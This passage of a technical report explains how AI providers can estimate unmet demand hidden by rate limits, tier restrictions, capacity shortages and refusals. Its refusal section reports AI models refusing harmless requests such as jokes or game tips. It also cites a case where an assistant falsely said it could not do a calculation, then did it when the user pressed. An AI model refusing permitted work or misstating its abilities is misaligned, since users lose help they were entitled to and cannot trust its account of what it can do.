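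The same bookkeeping works for a rate limit. Let B be the number of blocked attempts and S the number of served ones. Let p be the share of blocked attempts that users retry, and q the share of served requests that they repeat because the answer didn't settle the matter. The number of separate needs, F, is then:

F = (1 − p)B + (1 − q)S

Each need ends once, either with a blocked attempt that the user doesn't retry or with a served request that the user doesn't repeat. The term (1 − p)B therefore counts the needs that people gave up on. Suppose a log has 300 blocked attempts and 700 served requests, and users repeat 10% of served requests (q = 0.1). If users retry 80% of blocked attempts, there were 60 + 630 = 690 needs, of which 60 went unmet. If they retry half, there were 150 + 630 = 780 needs, of which 150 went unmet. Counting all 300 blocked attempts as unmet demand would overstate it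 by a factor of five in the first case and two in the second.

Daily totals of B and S aren't enough to estimate F, p and q together. Ding and colleagues showed this for call centres that don't know who is calling, and found that if one of the three is known, the other two can be estimated well. They tested the method on two phone lines of the city of Rotterdam, where most callers' numbers were visible. Given the true reconnect probability, the method estimated redial probabilities of 0.54 and 0.49; the true values were 0.49 and 0.40. Its estimates of fresh calls were still within about 3% of the truth on average, because few callers on those lines hung up.

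An AI service can count retries directly because it knows which account sent each request, but it must first define a retry. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which simulates a bank's call centre from historical records, counts any further call within 24 hours as a retry. For a limit that resets after five hours, a one-hour window would miss everyone who waited for the reset. In a chat, a follow-up question is usually a new need, so q should cover only repeated or reworded requests. Borrowing p from another setting is risky. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites an 85% immediate redial rate for emergency callers whose calls drop, about twice the Rotterdam rates.

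Software can retry as well. *CAP-AND-TRACK* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta sends requests to language models that analyse posts and live video. When a model provider refuses a request for lack of capacity, Meta's system requeues it and sends it again. In a test before launch, Meta replaced only the program that decides how fast to send requests. Refusals fell from about 23% of attempts to between 3% and 5% within two hours, and rose again when the old program resumed. If software resends every refused request until it succeeds, 1,000 requests become about 1,300 attempts at a refusal rate of 23% and about 1,040 at 4%. A provider that measured demand by counting attempts would record a fall of a fifth, although the customer had changed only its software. Meta can avoid this error by counting requests when they first enter its queue, but the provider doesn't see that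 queue.

Abandonment also has a slower effect, because people who cancel leave no user-days to correct. If the 12 heaviest users in the example cancelled, the next month's log would show lower demand and fewer capped users, and the situation would appear to have improved under every estimator above.

### Users who adapt to the limit

Inventory research usually assumes that demand doesn't depend on what the shop has in stock. In *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data*, Lugosi, Markakis and Neu (2017) let demand vary in almost any way over time, but not in response to the firm's stocking decisions. They consider it far-fetched that an entire market would adapt to one firm's inventory. That is reasonable for newspapers, but users of an AI service can each adapt to their own allowance without coordinating.

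Some users who reach a rate limit postpone their remaining requests. A user with a daily limit of 10 who wants to send 14 requests on Monday and 5 on Tuesday might send 10 on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. An estimator applied to single days will add missing requests to Monday and also count the 4 postponed requests on Tuesday. Repeating the estimate over whole weeks helps detect this double counting. If estimated unmet demand is large by the day but small by the week, most of the unmet daily requests were postponed.

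Others split their work between accounts. The estimator then counts some requests twice, adding to the first account requests that the second has already made, as it does when a colleague runs a prompt for someone else. *Diffusion-aware Censored Gaussian Processes for Demand Modelling* (Rodrigues, 2025) studies a similar problem in New York bike sharing, where people who find no bikes at one station walk to another. In a test with simulated shortages at four stations, a model that corrected for the shortages but ignored the walking estimated demand slightly less accurately than one with no correction (a typical error of 4.20 against 4.02). Modelling the movement between stations reduced the error to 2.98. An AI service could model movement between accounts by linking those that share a payment card or device, within its privacy rules.

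Rationing distorts the product-limit estimator most, because a user who stops early to save requests looks like one who has finished. If 10 of the 40 heavy users under the limit of 10 hold themselves to 7 requests, the number of user-days stopping at 7 rises from 60 to 70. The share wanting more than 7 falls from 0.40 to 0.35, every later share falls in proportion, and the minimum average drops from 9.06 to about 8.6. Recorded use would fall too, so the problem can't be detected from either figure.

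Random assignment does help detect rationing. Forty per cent of user-days under the limit of 10 now stop at 7, compared with 30% under the limit of 20, and without rationing the two shares should match. With 100 user-days in each group, a gap that size could easily be chance, but with thousands it would be strong evidence of rationing. The comparison can't detect rationing that is equally common under both limits. AI companies don't appear to have published figures on how many of their users ration, postpone or split their work, so a provider would have to measure these habits on its own service.

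### Testing an estimator with an artificial limit

The analyst can test the estimator on users whose full demand is known. The analyst takes people who had no effective limit, cuts off their records at an invented limit, runs the estimator on what remains, and compares the result with their actual use. Rodrigues calls this kind of simulated censoring standard practice, since nobody can observe true demand directly.

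Suppose a provider would have 200 user-days without a limit: 60 with 2 requests, 60 with 7, 32 with 12, 24 with 17 and 24 with 40. The true average is 11.46 requests. Capping a random half of the user-days at 10 requests and the other half at 20 would produce exactly the records in the example if each group split evenly between the two limits. The last column of the table shows the errors if the heaviest 24 user-days had 25 requests instead of 40, which would make the true average 9.66.

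| Estimator | Estimate | Error if the heaviest users wanted 40 | Error if they wanted 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded use | 7.88 | −31% | −18% |
| Product-limit, lowest value | 9.06 | −21% | −6% |
| Tobit or EM, normal curve | 8.99 | −22% | −7% |
| Tobit, exponential curve | 10.65 | −7% | +10% |

The exponential curve does best in one case and overshoots in the other, although the cut records are identical. The test's reliability therefore depends on how closely the people tested match those whose demand is unknown. Customers on an unlimited plan are a poor match, because their demand probably influenced their choice of plan. Ordinary users are a better match if the provider temporarily suspended their limit and no other limit, such as the weekly one on Codex, restricted their use.

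Gammelli and colleagues ran such a test on 379 days of bike rentals in three areas of Copenhagen. They treated the rentals as true demand, picked out the days when an area had run out of bikes, and reduced the figures for those days by between 0% and 100%. A model that ignored the reductions did about as well as the censored likelihood when the reductions were small and much worse when they were large. Leaving out the affected days gave reasonable results, though mostly not as good as those from the censored likelihood. The rentals treated as true demand were already too low on those days, because the bikes really had run out.

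The artificial limit should also be as severe as the real one. Price and colleagues repeated an earlier airline experiment in which booking limits affected up to 98% of flights. Even then, for one common type of flight, the limits hid an average of only about eight of the 140 days, so extending a straight line through the last few bookings worked well. This method did badly when the limits hid more. An AI provider should match both the share of users who reach the limit and, as far as it can judge, how far their demand goes beyond it. It should also cap every user's use at the limit rather than cut the use of randomly chosen users, because a real limit stops the heaviest users.

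Even a well-designed test of this kind misses how users respond to a limit. Its users never saw the invented limit, so they had no reason to retry, postpone, open a second account or ration. A test on groups that really had different limits can capture some of these responses. The analyst fits the model only to the group with the limit of 10, then predicts the other group's recorded use under its limit of 20. In the example, the exponential curve gives an average demand of 670 / 60 = 11.17 and predicts recorded use of 9.30, close to the actual 9.06. If users with the lower limit had been rationing heavily, the prediction would probably have been too low.

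## Estimating demand for models and features that a user's tier withholds

A user whose plan excludes a model leaves no record of wanting it, unlike a user who reaches a rate limit. In October 2026, ChatGPT's Chat tab used GPT-6 Sol on paid plans such as Plus and GPT-6 Luna on the Free and Go plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Among the Pro plans, only the $500-a-month one included the "Ultrafast" version of GPT-6 Astra, and customers on the cheaper ones could not unlock it by buying credits.

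Some people who want a withheld model use whatever their plan includes, which makes the substitute look more popular than it is. Others go to a rival service or do the work themselves, and leave no trace in the log. To estimate demand for the withheld model, an analyst needs a *choice model*, a formula that predicts what share of people will choose each available option and how those shares change when an option is removed.

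### The logit formula

The most widely used choice model is the multinomial logit. It gives each option j a weight θⱼ that measures its appeal, and it sets the weight of choosing nothing at 1. If S is the set of options on offer, the probability that a user picks option j is:

P(j) = θⱼ / (1 + sum of θₖ over every option k in S)

Suppose model A has a weight of 2, model B a weight of 1, and choosing neither a weight of 1. When a plan offers both models, the weights add up to 4, so 50% of users choose A, 25% choose B and 25% choose neither. If the plan withholds A, the remaining weights add up to 2, so half the users choose B and the other half choose neither and don't appear in the log.

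Of every 100 potential users, 50 want A, 25 want B and 25 want neither. When A is withheld, the number choosing B rises from 25 to 50, so half of B's users would have preferred A. The other 25 who wanted A are missing from the usage data, along with the 25 who wanted neither model.

An analyst cannot estimate A's weight from the log of a plan that has never included A. If the weight were 20 instead of 2, 91% of users would want A, but with A withheld, half would still choose B and half would still be absent from the log. The analyst needs data from a period when A was available, or from similar users who had access to it.

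Suppose the service offers A for a month and then withdraws it. The log shows 50 people a day choosing A and 25 choosing B during the offer, and 50 a day choosing B afterwards. Let λ be the unknown number of potential users a day, and a and b the two weights:

- λa / (1 + a + b) = 50
- λb / (1 + a + b) = 25
- λb / (1 + b) = 50

The first two equations give a = 2b. Dividing the third by the second gives (1 + 3b) / (1 + b) = 2, so b = 1, a = 2 and λ = 100. These values imply that 25 people a day wanted neither model, although they never appeared in the log.

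Staged launches create variation in access that can help estimate hidden demand. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol to Pro users first and then to Plus, so it could compare the same Plus users' behavior before and after they got the model. Comparing Plus with Pro users on a single day would be less reliable, because users choose their own plans.

### When substitution is not proportional

The calculation assumes *proportional substitution*, meaning that when A disappears, its users divide among the remaining options in the same ratio as everyone else. In the example, they split evenly between B and nothing because the two have equal weights. An even split is unlikely if B is a smaller version of A that handles most of the same work, or if people choose A for tasks that B can't do.

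| What A's 50 users do when the plan withholds A | People choosing B | People absent from the log |
|---|---|---|
| All settle for B | 75 | 25 |
| Half settle for B, as the logit predicts | 50 | 50 |
| None settles for B | 25 | 75 |

Demand for A is 50 in every row, but the number of people who wanted A and end up with no model ranges from 0 to 50. The logit also gives bad estimates when it is fitted to a row where substitution isn't proportional. If all of A's users settle for B, the best fit puts the number of people who wanted neither model at zero, when the true number is 25. If none settles for B, the estimated number of potential users grows without limit. An absurd estimate of λ is therefore a sign that substitution isn't proportional, but smaller departures from proportionality give believable estimates.

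Survey data suggest that the assumption fails badly when an analyst lumps all uses of AI together. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 US adults who already used AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. For coding, the shares were 39% for ChatGPT, 33% for Claude and 15% for Gemini.

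Suppose ChatGPT withheld a coding feature and the affected users moved to rivals. Proportional substitution based on overall shares predicts that 17% of them would go to Claude (7 of the 42 percentage points that don't belong to ChatGPT) and 61% to Gemini. Based on coding shares, it predicts 54% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. Fitting the model separately for each kind of task avoids using overall shares to predict where coding users go, though people who code with ChatGPT may still have different second choices from people who code with something else.

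### Absent from one log, served by another company

About 43% of the people in Zou's survey named different main assistants for different kinds of task. The figure was 51% among Claude's main users and 38% among Gemini's. People who already divide their tasks this way can easily switch providers for a single task. A request that never reaches OpenAI may be unmet demand for OpenAI even though Claude answered it, so a provider can't assume that the absent half in the logit example went without help.

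Zou also asked which assistant people turn to when their main one is unavailable. The answers are the data needed to fit a choice model, but the paper's tables don't include them. Even if they did, the answers would cover only people who already use AI and belong to an online survey panel. Price also keeps some people out, since cost was the leading reason respondents gave for declining to use AI for coding, work or looking things up.

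The survey included an experiment that a provider could adapt to a withheld model. Each person chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, or neither. The plans varied independently in price and in how they handled the user's data, and Zou used a logit model to estimate the dollar value of each feature. Keeping human reviewers out of conversations, for example, was worth $11.20 a month. A provider could add "includes the strongest model" to the list of features and estimate its value before releasing the model to anyone. Zou left the "neither" answers out of the estimation, so these results describe only people who would take some plan. A provider that wants to know how many more people would sign up has to include those answers. It should also expect people to overstate what they would pay, because the choices don't involve real money.

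### Models that run out at an unrecorded time

Some plans include a model only until the user reaches a usage limit. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). An analyst who has only daily totals for each model cannot tell which requests to the smaller model were made after the user reached the limit on the larger one.

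Vending machines have the same problem, because the owner counts the stock only at each refill. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026) give an example in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*. A machine starts with 2, 3 and 2 units of three products, eight customers come, and the machine sells 2, 1 and 2 units. The customers' choices could have come in 1,680 different orders that fit this record, but the orders are not equally likely, because a product that sells out early changes the options for later customers.

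Earlier methods listed, sampled or approximated these orders, which becomes very slow with many products. Wang and colleagues avoid the orders by replacing the line of customers with independent random clocks, one for each product and one for leaving without buying. Each clock rings at a rate equal to its option's weight, and a product's count stops once it reaches the stock level. If customers follow the logit formula, the sequence of counted rings has the same probabilities as the sequence of choices.

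At any fixed moment the clocks are independent, so the probability of the record is found by multiplying one term for each product. The term is the probability of exactly the observed number of rings if the product is still in stock, and of at least as many rings as there were units if it sold out. The sold-out term works like the Tobit likelihood, where a capped user contributes the whole area above the limit. Combining these probabilities over all possible moments takes a single integral, however many products there are. The method estimated demand for 2,000 products from 2,000 refill periods in under ten minutes.

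In a simulation with ten products, where about a quarter of the product records ended in a sell-out, a logit that ignored the sell-outs had a typical error of 14.4% with 200 periods and 14.0% with 500. The exact method's error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%. When half the records ended in a sell-out, the simple logit's error was about 28%, and extra data again made almost no difference. The simulated customers all followed the logit formula, so the simulation did not test how the method would perform if substitution were not proportional. Wang and colleagues list earlier studies that allow more flexible substitution, but most of them had to take the number of customers as known.

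The exact method can estimate both the number of customers and the weights if there are at least two products and the average number of customers stays the same from period to period. With only one product, it can't separate the number of customers from the weights. Fifty requests a day could come from 100 people, half of whom choose the model, or from 500 people, a tenth of whom do. With two products, sell-outs provide the variation needed to separate them, because sales of the second product rise when the first runs out.

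An AI company that records the time of every request can see when each user's allowance ran out, but it should still treat the last request before the switch with care. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Liu and others found that logit estimates are biased even when every choice and sell-out time is known, and removed the bias by dropping the purchases that triggered the sell-outs.

Automatic fallback creates a further difficulty that shops don't have. A shopper who takes a second-choice drink prefers it to nothing, but when ChatGPT switches a user to a smaller model, the next answer comes from that model whether or not the user wanted it. The requests the user sends after noticing the change are better evidence of whether they prefer the smaller model to nothing.

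### Options that users may not know about

The analyst may also be wrong about which options each user had. A staged rollout may not have reached an account yet, or a user may never have opened the menu that contains the stronger model. Economists call this the problem of hidden or latent choice sets. Agarwal and Somaini study it in "Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints" (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026), and *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) cites their paper among several on the topic.

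Suppose 25% of users choose model A. Perhaps everyone knew about A and a quarter preferred it, or perhaps only half knew about it and half of those preferred it. Making A more prominent would not change its use in the first case but could double it in the second.

To separate awareness from preference, the analyst needs something that changes whether people can find A without changing how much they like it. A notice shown to a random group might do this. If everyone in that group read the notice and 40% chose A, then 40% is the true preference. If 25% of the other users chose A, only 62.5% of them (25/40) knew about it. If some people ignored the notice, true preference is above 40% and the analyst needs more information. Something that changes how much people want A but not their access to it, such as a deadline at work, can then help. A notice that also advertises A makes the comparison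 invalid, because it may create some of the demand being measured.

### The jump in reasoning use after GPT-5

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 seems to offer a rare chance to observe demand that had been hidden. On August 10, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the share of free users using reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, each day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among Plus users, it had risen from 7% to 24%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quoted the figures on a blog, thought they showed how few people had used the old menu to switch from the default model, GPT-4o.

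The rise among Plus users can't be explained by their tier withholding reasoning models, because they could already choose one before the launch. At most, the old menu made the option easy to miss. Some free users were also using reasoning models before the launch, so the free tier had not withheld them completely.

GPT‑5 changed who chose the model, and it did so for all users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a router, a program that chose between the fast model and the reasoning model for each request. The choice depended on factors such as the difficulty of the question and whether the user had asked it to "think hard", and OpenAI also trained the router on users' behaviour. A person whose question went to the reasoning model counted as a user of it. Many may not have known they were using it, because TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased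 rate limit* reported that Altman was still promising a change to show people which model was answering.

A router can produce figures like these by sending only a small share of requests to the reasoning model. If a person sends ten messages a day and the router randomly picks reasoning for one message in a hundred, the person has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being counted as a reasoning user that day. At 2.7 messages in a hundred, the chance is 24%. Routing alone could therefore account for the whole rise in both groups.

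Novelty probably contributed to the increase, because people try things out in the first few days after a launch. No later figures from Altman's series show whether the increase lasted. But OpenAI had also warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach all free users, which would have held the 7% down.

Higher limits probably explain little of the growth in reasoning use. OpenAI sharply cut the number of reasoning requests that paying users could make before raising it to 3,000 messages a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. The Stack reported that Altman cited this growth as a reason for raising limits, so at least some of it came first. Altman was also counting people, and a bigger quota mainly adds messages from people who already use reasoning.

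After complaints, OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. A log that separates people who selected Thinking from those Auto sent there would show how much reasoning users actively wanted.

OpenAI later removed automatic switching for free users on December 11, 2025, saying it wanted to maximize choice, and for Plus and Pro users on September 14, 2026, except for switches made for safety. Users could still select reasoning themselves. If daily use of reasoning among free users stayed near 7% after the December change, most of it was probably deliberate. If it fell back towards 1%, routing had produced most of the increase, although some people who liked the reasoning answers may not have found the menu. Neither announcement included usage figures. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the model's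 standard thinking time because it had observed that people preferred faster responses, which hints that some routed users would have preferred a quick answer.

The jump is therefore weak evidence of unmet demand. It shows that a default can more than triple the number of people who use a model, which matters for planning capacity. But Altman's figures don't measure how many of those people would have asked for the model.

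### When capacity sets the number

A provider sometimes withholds a model from new customers because it doesn't have enough computers. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would serve paying ChatGPT users first and could support only about 30% growth in use of its API, the service for developers. If API use had then grown by 30% and stopped, that growth would have measured OpenAI's capacity rather than demand for the API.

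Economists studied this problem in housing and credit. Fair and Jaffee (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, considered markets where the price does not balance supply and demand, so the quantity traded is the smaller of the two, Q = min(D, S). Usage under a rate limit C is similarly min(D, C), except that the analyst knows C and usually has to estimate S. Suppose demand for a model stays at 1,400 requests an hour while capacity rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Logged requests rise from 1,000 to 1,400 an hour, which looks like a 40% rise in demand.

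Three of Jaffee and Fair's four methods use price changes to infer whether supply or demand set the quantity sold. A rising price suggests that buyers wanted more than sellers had, so the quantity measures supply, and a falling price suggests that it measures demand. Two years later, Kelejian and Fair (1974), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, had to modify one of these methods so that its estimates would approach the true values as data accumulated. The fourth method uses no price information and estimates which side was smaller together with the model's other unknowns. Nelson and Maddala (1974), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, derived likelihoods for versions with and without a price signal.

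The price of an AI subscription doesn't normally rise in a busy week, so it can't show when demand exceeds capacity. Waiting time could show this instead. For example, the backlog of applications to Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that the number of approvals depends on how fast its staff can work. An analyst also needs events that change only demand, such as a tax deadline, and events that change only capacity, such as the opening of a data centre. If demand exceeded capacity in every week on record, the amount supplied is only a minimum estimate of demand.

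The min(D, S) rule can fail. Maddala, in *Methods of Estimation for Models of Markets with Bounded Price Variation*, distinguishes markets where the shorter side sets the quantity traded from markets where no trade happens unless the two sides match. A provider that closes sign-ups when it runs short of capacity is nearer to the second kind, and its count of zero new customers measures neither demand nor supply. Unsatisfied demand also moves to other markets, and Ito (1980), in *Methods of Estimation for Multi-Market Disequilibrium Models*, built a two-market model to account for this. For an AI company, the second market could be the smaller model that people use while they wait.

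### People who never apply

Vetted access also leaves out people who would qualify but expect a refusal. Research on small-business lending calls their counterparts *discouraged borrowers*, who need a loan and might well get one but don't apply because they think the bank will turn them down.

A simple model shows how applications can undercount demand. Let V be the value of access, p the person's estimate of the chance of approval, and c the effort of applying. A person applies only if pV is greater than c. Suppose 400 laboratories would each save 30 hours of work with a restricted model, and the application takes 10 hours. Half of them put their chances at 50%, so they expect to save 15 hours and apply. The other half put their chances at 25%, so they expect to save 7.5 hours and don't apply. The provider receives 200 applications, although 400 laboratories want the model.

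If the provider then announces that it approves 60% of applicants, and everyone believes it, all 400 laboratories expect to save 18 hours. Applications double even though no laboratory wants the model more than before. Applications can therefore rise because laboratories learn that approval is more likely than they thought, and a provider that treats this rise as growth in demand will overestimate next year's demand.

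The rules of OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan, which opened for applications in October 2026, can hide demand. The plan gives approved academic laboratories up to 30 ChatGPT seats free for up to a year. Access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, requires a separate "trusted-access" approval. A laboratory with 50 interested members can receive only 30 seats, so its demand is censored. Only the head of a laboratory can apply, so a postdoctoral researcher whose supervisor doesn't apply leaves no record. Laboratories outside US universities can't apply yet, and those whose university has an Enterprise agreement must use the university's own process. The number of applications could therefore be low even if interest is high.

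Discouragement is likely to vary between programmes. ChatGPT for Clinicians is free to verified clinicians in the United States, and a doctor there can be fairly sure of qualifying. A small security firm applying for the higher levels of Anthropic's cyber programme has to gather more evidence and may struggle to predict whether it will be enough, so c is higher and p is lower. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of how many qualified people do not apply.

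Rejected applicants are a poor guide to people who never applied, because anyone who applied either valued access highly or thought the odds were good. Lending researchers survey firms whether or not they applied for credit, and ask those that didn't whether they needed it and why they didn't apply. A provider could do the same with a list of laboratories or security firms from outside its own records. Some would claim a need that they wouldn't spend ten hours on, since saying yes in a survey takes little effort. To filter out some of them, the provider could ask for a short description of the intended project, or tell respondents who meet the conditions that they do and count how many then apply.

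## Estimating what refused users wanted and what they did next

Even when a service logs a refused prompt, it still has to estimate whether the request was legitimate and what the user would have done after an answer. Researchers have studied both questions on real language models, so their evidence applies more directly than the methods borrowed from shops and airlines. But most of it comes from public research sites and from models that newer ones have since surpassed.

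### Sorting the refusals

A list of refusals includes correct refusals, where the provider's policy forbids the answer; mistaken refusals, where the policy allows it; and cases of inability, where the model couldn't have done the task even if it hadn't refused. Only mistaken refusals count as unmet legitimate demand.

The reason given in a refusal is a poor guide to which case applies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 recent models and had another model label the 3,200 replies. About 77% of the replies didn't comply. Of these, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, 1% cited inability and 23% gave no reason. Every prompt in this test was harmful, so inability would be more common in ordinary traffic.

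An assistant's claim that it can't do something can also be false. O'Brien and colleagues describe a conversation in which the assistant said it couldn't run the code for a probability question and that the calculation would be too complex to do by hand. When the user pressed for an approximation, it calculated one of about 1.62%.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled replies to separate ethical refusals from technical ones. It was 88% accurate on replies it hadn't seen. The replies came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Among nearly 100,000 replies, the classifier found 2,655 ethical refusals and 3,202 technical ones, so an analyst who attributed both kinds to safety gates would count more than twice the true number of safety refusals. Searching for phrases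 such as "I cannot" could inflate the count even more, because another 6,965 replies mentioned an ethical or technical concern but still attempted the task.

Separating correct refusals from mistaken ones is harder. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, and found that 70% of the ethical refusals answered prompts the tool didn't flag. Some of these prompts asked for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat at video games. This suggests that many refusals were mistaken, but the 70% isn't a measure of how many, because a provider's policy may forbid things the tool doesn't flag.

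Sometimes even a perfect reader couldn't tell from the prompt alone whether a user's motive was harmless or harmful. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 45 queries that each fit both kinds of motive. For instance, a request for classic jokes might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wants to rework the jokes to offend a group of people.

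### How labelling errors change the totals

Suppose a service has 1,000 refusals, of which 900 are correct and 100 are mistaken, and a labeller judges each kind accurately 90% of the time. The labeller marks 90 of the mistaken refusals as mistaken, but also 90 of the correct ones, for a total of 180, nearly twice the true number. The errors don't cancel because the labeller wrongly marks 90 correct refusals as mistaken but misses only 10 mistaken ones.

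If the analyst knows the labeller's error rates from a hand-checked sample, a simple formula corrects the total:

true share = (marked share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, or 100 mistaken refusals, but it is sensitive to the error rates. If the estimate from the hand-checked sample had wrongly put the labeller's accuracy at 95% on both kinds, the result would have been (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.144, or 144 mistaken refusals.

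Labellers can agree at a high rate overall and still disagree widely about refusals. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared two AI judges that agreed on 89% of first replies. But the second judge classed 82% of the study's labelled refusals as answers in one set of conversations with GPT-4o mini. The number of refusals fell from 978 to 339 when the second judge did all the labelling. Kireyev suspects that many of the disputed replies were soft refusals, which decline one thing and offer another.

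### A natural experiment in refusals

Kireyev mainly asked whether a refusal makes users stop the conversation. The obvious test is to answer a random share of the prompts that a model normally refuses. But answering risky prompts raises ethical problems, and a company that builds its product on another company's model usually can't change what that model refuses.

Kireyev instead used the randomness in language models' output. A model normally chooses each word partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. In one set of GPT-4 Turbo logs, ten conversations opened with the same request for the synopsis of an episode based on the film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises a cousin to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once. This is a natural experiment, in which chance assigns refusals roughly as a researcher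 would in a deliberate experiment.

Exact repeats are too rare to support the whole study, so Kireyev also compared similar prompts:

1. An AI judge labelled the first reply in each conversation as a refusal or not.
2. Software turned the opening prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and a moderation tool scored how risky it was.
3. Kireyev kept the prompts with a risk score above 0.01, because that is where refusals occur.
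4. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the first reply.

The quantity to estimate is the *effect on the refused*. Let Y(1) equal 1 if a user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same for an answer. The effect is:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | the model refused]

E is the average over only the conversations in which the model refused. The log records what these users did after the refusal. The analyst has to estimate what they would have done after an answer, using similar prompts that the model did answer. This estimate requires overlap, and the embedding and risk score must capture everything that affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues.

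### Adjusting for the kind of prompt

An invented example shows why the comparison needs similar prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Answered | Continued after an answer | Refused | Continued after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Risky | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |

Overall, 57% of answered users continued (570 of 1,000), compared with 30% of refused users (150 of 500), a raw gap of 27 percentage points. But most of the refused prompts were risky, and people who send risky prompts continue less often even after an answer.

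The gap is 10 points for ordinary prompts and 5 for risky ones. The model refused 100 ordinary and 400 risky prompts, so refusal lowered the continuation rate among the refused by (100 × 10 + 400 × 5) / 500 = 6 points. If the model had answered everyone, 180 of the 500 would have continued instead of 150. The refusals therefore ended 30 conversations, while the raw gap implies 135.

The average effect over all 1,500 prompts is a loss of (1,000 × 10 + 500 × 5) / 1,500 = 8.3 points. That figure would be relevant to a plan to refuse everybody, but the right figure for measuring the loss from existing refusals is 6 points.

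Real prompts don't fall into two groups, so one solution is *matching*, which pairs each refused prompt with a similar answered one and compares what the two users did. Close matches are scarce. For Vicuna-13b, Kireyev's stricter matching found 61 pairs among 537 refusals. Matching on the risk score alone gives more pairs but worse ones, such as a request for Python code to "destroy world" paired with a medical exam question about a facial nerve.

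Kireyev's main results therefore come from a *doubly robust* estimator, which uses all the conversations and two predictions for each. The first, m, is the probability that the user would continue after an answer. The second, e, is the propensity, here the probability that the model refuses the prompt. With Y equal to 1 if the user continued and 0 if not, the estimate is:

τ = (1 / number of refusals) × [ sum over refused of (Y − m) − sum over answered of (e / (1 − e)) × (Y − m) ]

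The first sum compares refused users with the prediction for an answer. The second checks that prediction on users who did get an answer, giving the most weight to prompts of the kind the model usually refuses. (The main text of Kireyev's paper prints the formula for the average effect over all prompts, while its worked example uses the version for the refused.)

In the invented example, m's correct predictions are 60% for ordinary prompts and 30% for risky ones. The first sum is then 150 − 180 = −30 and the second is zero, so the estimate is −30 / 500, a loss of 6 percentage points.

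Suppose the analyst wrongly predicts 57% for everyone. The first sum becomes 150 − 285 = −135. The propensities are 0.1 for ordinary prompts and 0.8 for risky ones, which give weights of 1/9 and 4, so the second sum is (1/9) × (540 − 513) + 4 × (30 − 57) = −105. Subtracting it leaves −30, the same answer as before. The answer is also the same if the propensity is wrong but m is right, because the second sum stays at zero. This is why the method is called doubly robust. If the analyst gets both predictions wrong by ignoring the kind of prompt, the estimate is again the raw gap of 27 points.

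With real data, both predictions come from machine-learning models. Kireyev split the conversations into five parts and predicted each part with models trained on the other four, so no model was trained on the conversations it predicted.

### What refusals did to 15 models' conversations

Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two public datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appeared in more than one pool of conversations, which made 19 model-pool pairs. Thirteen pairs met the study's standards for precision, including at least 500 refusals. In the table, "enriched" marks a pool in which Kireyev deliberately included more risky prompts.

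| Model and pool | Refusals | Change in the share continuing (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, enriched | 884 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, enriched | 5,943 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | 600 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, enriched | 2,311 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 540 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
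| Vicuna-13b | 537 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, enriched | 766 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | 898 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o, enriched | 1,952 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, general traffic | 978 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, enriched | 2,994 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, no chat training | 1,226 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, enriched | 2,613 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

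In seven of the 13 pairs, refusals clearly reduced the share of users who continued, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, the range includes zero. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, a drop of 13.4 points across 5,943 refusals means refusals ended about 800 conversations.

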